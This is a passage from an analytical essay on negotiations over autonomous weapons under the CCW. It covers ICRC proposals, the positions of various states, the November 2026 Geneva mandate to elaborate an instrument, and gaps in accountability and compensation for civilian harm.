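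The provision on investigations may have been the most useful one for victims. Under it, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Existing duties to investigate generally begin with a suspected war crime, but this one would also have covered possible violations that are not crimes. For example, an army would have had to preserve the data after its weapon destroyed a civilian lorry, even if nobody suspected the crew of wrongdoing.

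This part of the text seems to have become shorter. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one of the final paragraphs to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters. He may have meant the paragraph on investigations. France later listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects missing from the adopted report.

The report is not binding. Türkiye put on record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. It also said that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has.

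### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC supports the draft elements as a basis for negotiations but thinks a treaty needs stricter rules. The elements' provision on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit comes close to the ban the ICRC wants on unpredictable weapons, but they contain no equivalent of its proposed ban on weapons that target people. That ban would cover any autonomous weapon meant to be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

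The ban would forbid using an automatic gun to defend a base against soldiers storming it at night, and an army might object to that. The ICRC answers that it can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. This mostly holds even in a fenced strip of desert with no civilians for miles, because some of the attackers might be wounded or trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch also wants the ban, though Docherty told the group that the ban could wait for negotiations.

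For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use. It also wants a ban on using them where civilians are present, and a person able to step in. It particularly criticised the loss of the restriction on targets, and asked states to restore it as a rule that armies may use these weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

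That rule would make the Zaporizhzhia case much simpler. Under existing law, a court has to establish whether the petrol station was supplying Ukraine's army, and the evidence may be secret. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not target a propane tank at a petrol station, regardless of who bought fuel there. A claimant would only need to show what the software was designed to detect. Ukrainian experts say they have read this in the code. The ban on weapons that target people, however, would not have applied to the strike.

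The rule would also forbid some lawful and fairly safe attacks. If soldiers had turned an isolated farmhouse into a command post, an army could bomb it but could not send an autonomous weapon to find it. Armies that expect jamming will not want to give up such attacks. The ICRC might answer that this loss is acceptable because crews and courts could apply the rule without guessing.

### Whether existing law is enough

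Russia and the United States both accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree with supporters of a treaty about whether the law needs additions. At a preparatory meeting for the review conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm done by war. It also said that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide what form this control takes.

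The Lieber Institute identifies three recurring arguments in American statements. The first is that existing law requires human judgement in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards could put an army at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. The third is that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon beforehand.

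Supporters of a treaty can accept most of the American description of the law and still find the law insufficient. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. Russia's position illustrates this concern. If each state decides for itself what human control means, Russia can say that the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone had enough of it, and there would be no agreed standard for refuting that claim.

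The American argument about flexibility is also directed against a stricter rule than most supporters want. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a destroyer in the Red Sea whose operator approves an attack by a loitering munition, a drone that circles while searching for a target. It suggests that a rigid rule on meaningful human control could force such operators to steer everything by hand. But Roff and Moyes' version does not require manual steering, and neither did the Geneva draft. The operator also approves the attack, so the example does little to show that no additional rules are needed for weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention.

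The argument that enemies will ignore the rules is harder to answer. Russia already belongs to Additional Protocol I, which bans attacks on civilian objects, but that did not protect Ukraine's petrol stations. A new treaty would do little against a government that deliberately breaks the existing one. States can also leave treaties under pressure. In March, Reuters reported in ThePrint that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they feared Russia. Supporters can reply that many violations are not deliberate, and that an ordinary officer can use a clear rule to decide when to refuse an order.

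India wants any framework to keep pace with technology without stigmatising it or hindering legitimate research. This is a good reason to write rules about effects and human control rather than particular kinds of software. The December draft largely did so, since it covered simple programs as well as machine learning.

There are options between a treaty and nothing, and a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers are weighing a range of them. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. For example, the bans could be binding, while technical advice on testing stayed in a document that experts can update every year. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL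 to these weapons. Such exchanges would help honest governments learn from each other, but victims could not rely on them in court.

### The November conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count, but it measured broader support, since a state can want a binding instrument without endorsing this text.

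These majorities could not decide the matter because the CCW works by consensus, which lets any party block a decision. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, as naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the effort to start them.

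Opinions varied more widely at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate. Panama also suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions. France favoured negotiations but would accept less. India wanted more time for deliberation, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several years, more annual sessions and specialist subgroups. China supported developing rules within the CCW and called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

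The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Its president, Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to the AFP report *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni said the work should clarify which weapons IHL allows states to forbid and which they can regulate.

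Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found the outcome disappointing. They have a point, since Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty, and the mandate neither mentions such negotiations nor commits states to them. But the group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and now states have agreed to produce one. The two years could still end with a political declaration or no agreement.

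Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules more quickly. But the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence what manufacturers sell and what allies are willing to use together, but it would not bind the army that launched the Molniya.

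### What the draft would do for accountability

The elements would probably help most when people fail to find out what their weapon does. When the colonel hides the engineers' glare report from her crews, for example, the crews' ignorance may protect her as well as them. The December draft would have expected the state to ensure that crews and commanders understood the weapon's limitations. If the state had accepted this as a binding duty, hiding the report could put the state in breach, even though the crews were innocent.

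The elements would help much less with criminal prosecution. They create no new offence, do not make recklessness sufficient for conviction at the ICC, and do not change the rule that command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. Better training and clearer orders would produce more evidence of what people knew, but that knowledge would often still not be enough to convict them at the ICC.

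Problems of proof might shrink if states had to investigate incidents and keep traceable records, but the provisions on both were among those that became weaker or uncertain in September. States could strengthen these provisions in the next two years without settling the argument about meaningful human control. For instance, they could agree that armies must preserve a weapon's records after any unexpected civilian death. A government that opposes limits on its weapons might accept this rule more readily than those limits, although it would still resist showing the records to outsiders.

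The December draft did not provide for compensation. If a well-tested weapon killed the driver of a lorry carrying solar panels and nobody had broken a rule, the driver's family would be no better off under the elements than under existing law. The ICRC's restriction of targets to military objectives by nature might not help them either, because the user had aimed the weapon at radars and reasonably trusted it. The ICRC's ban on using these weapons near civilians would help only if it covered civilians whose presence nobody could have expected.

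A rule against weapons with unforeseeable effects would ban the kind of machine Sparrow worries about, one that acts for reasons its commander cannot predict. An army that used one anyway would break the rule by launching it, whatever the machine then did. The violation would not prove that the commander deserves moral blame for every death that followed, but it would give investigators a human decision to start from.
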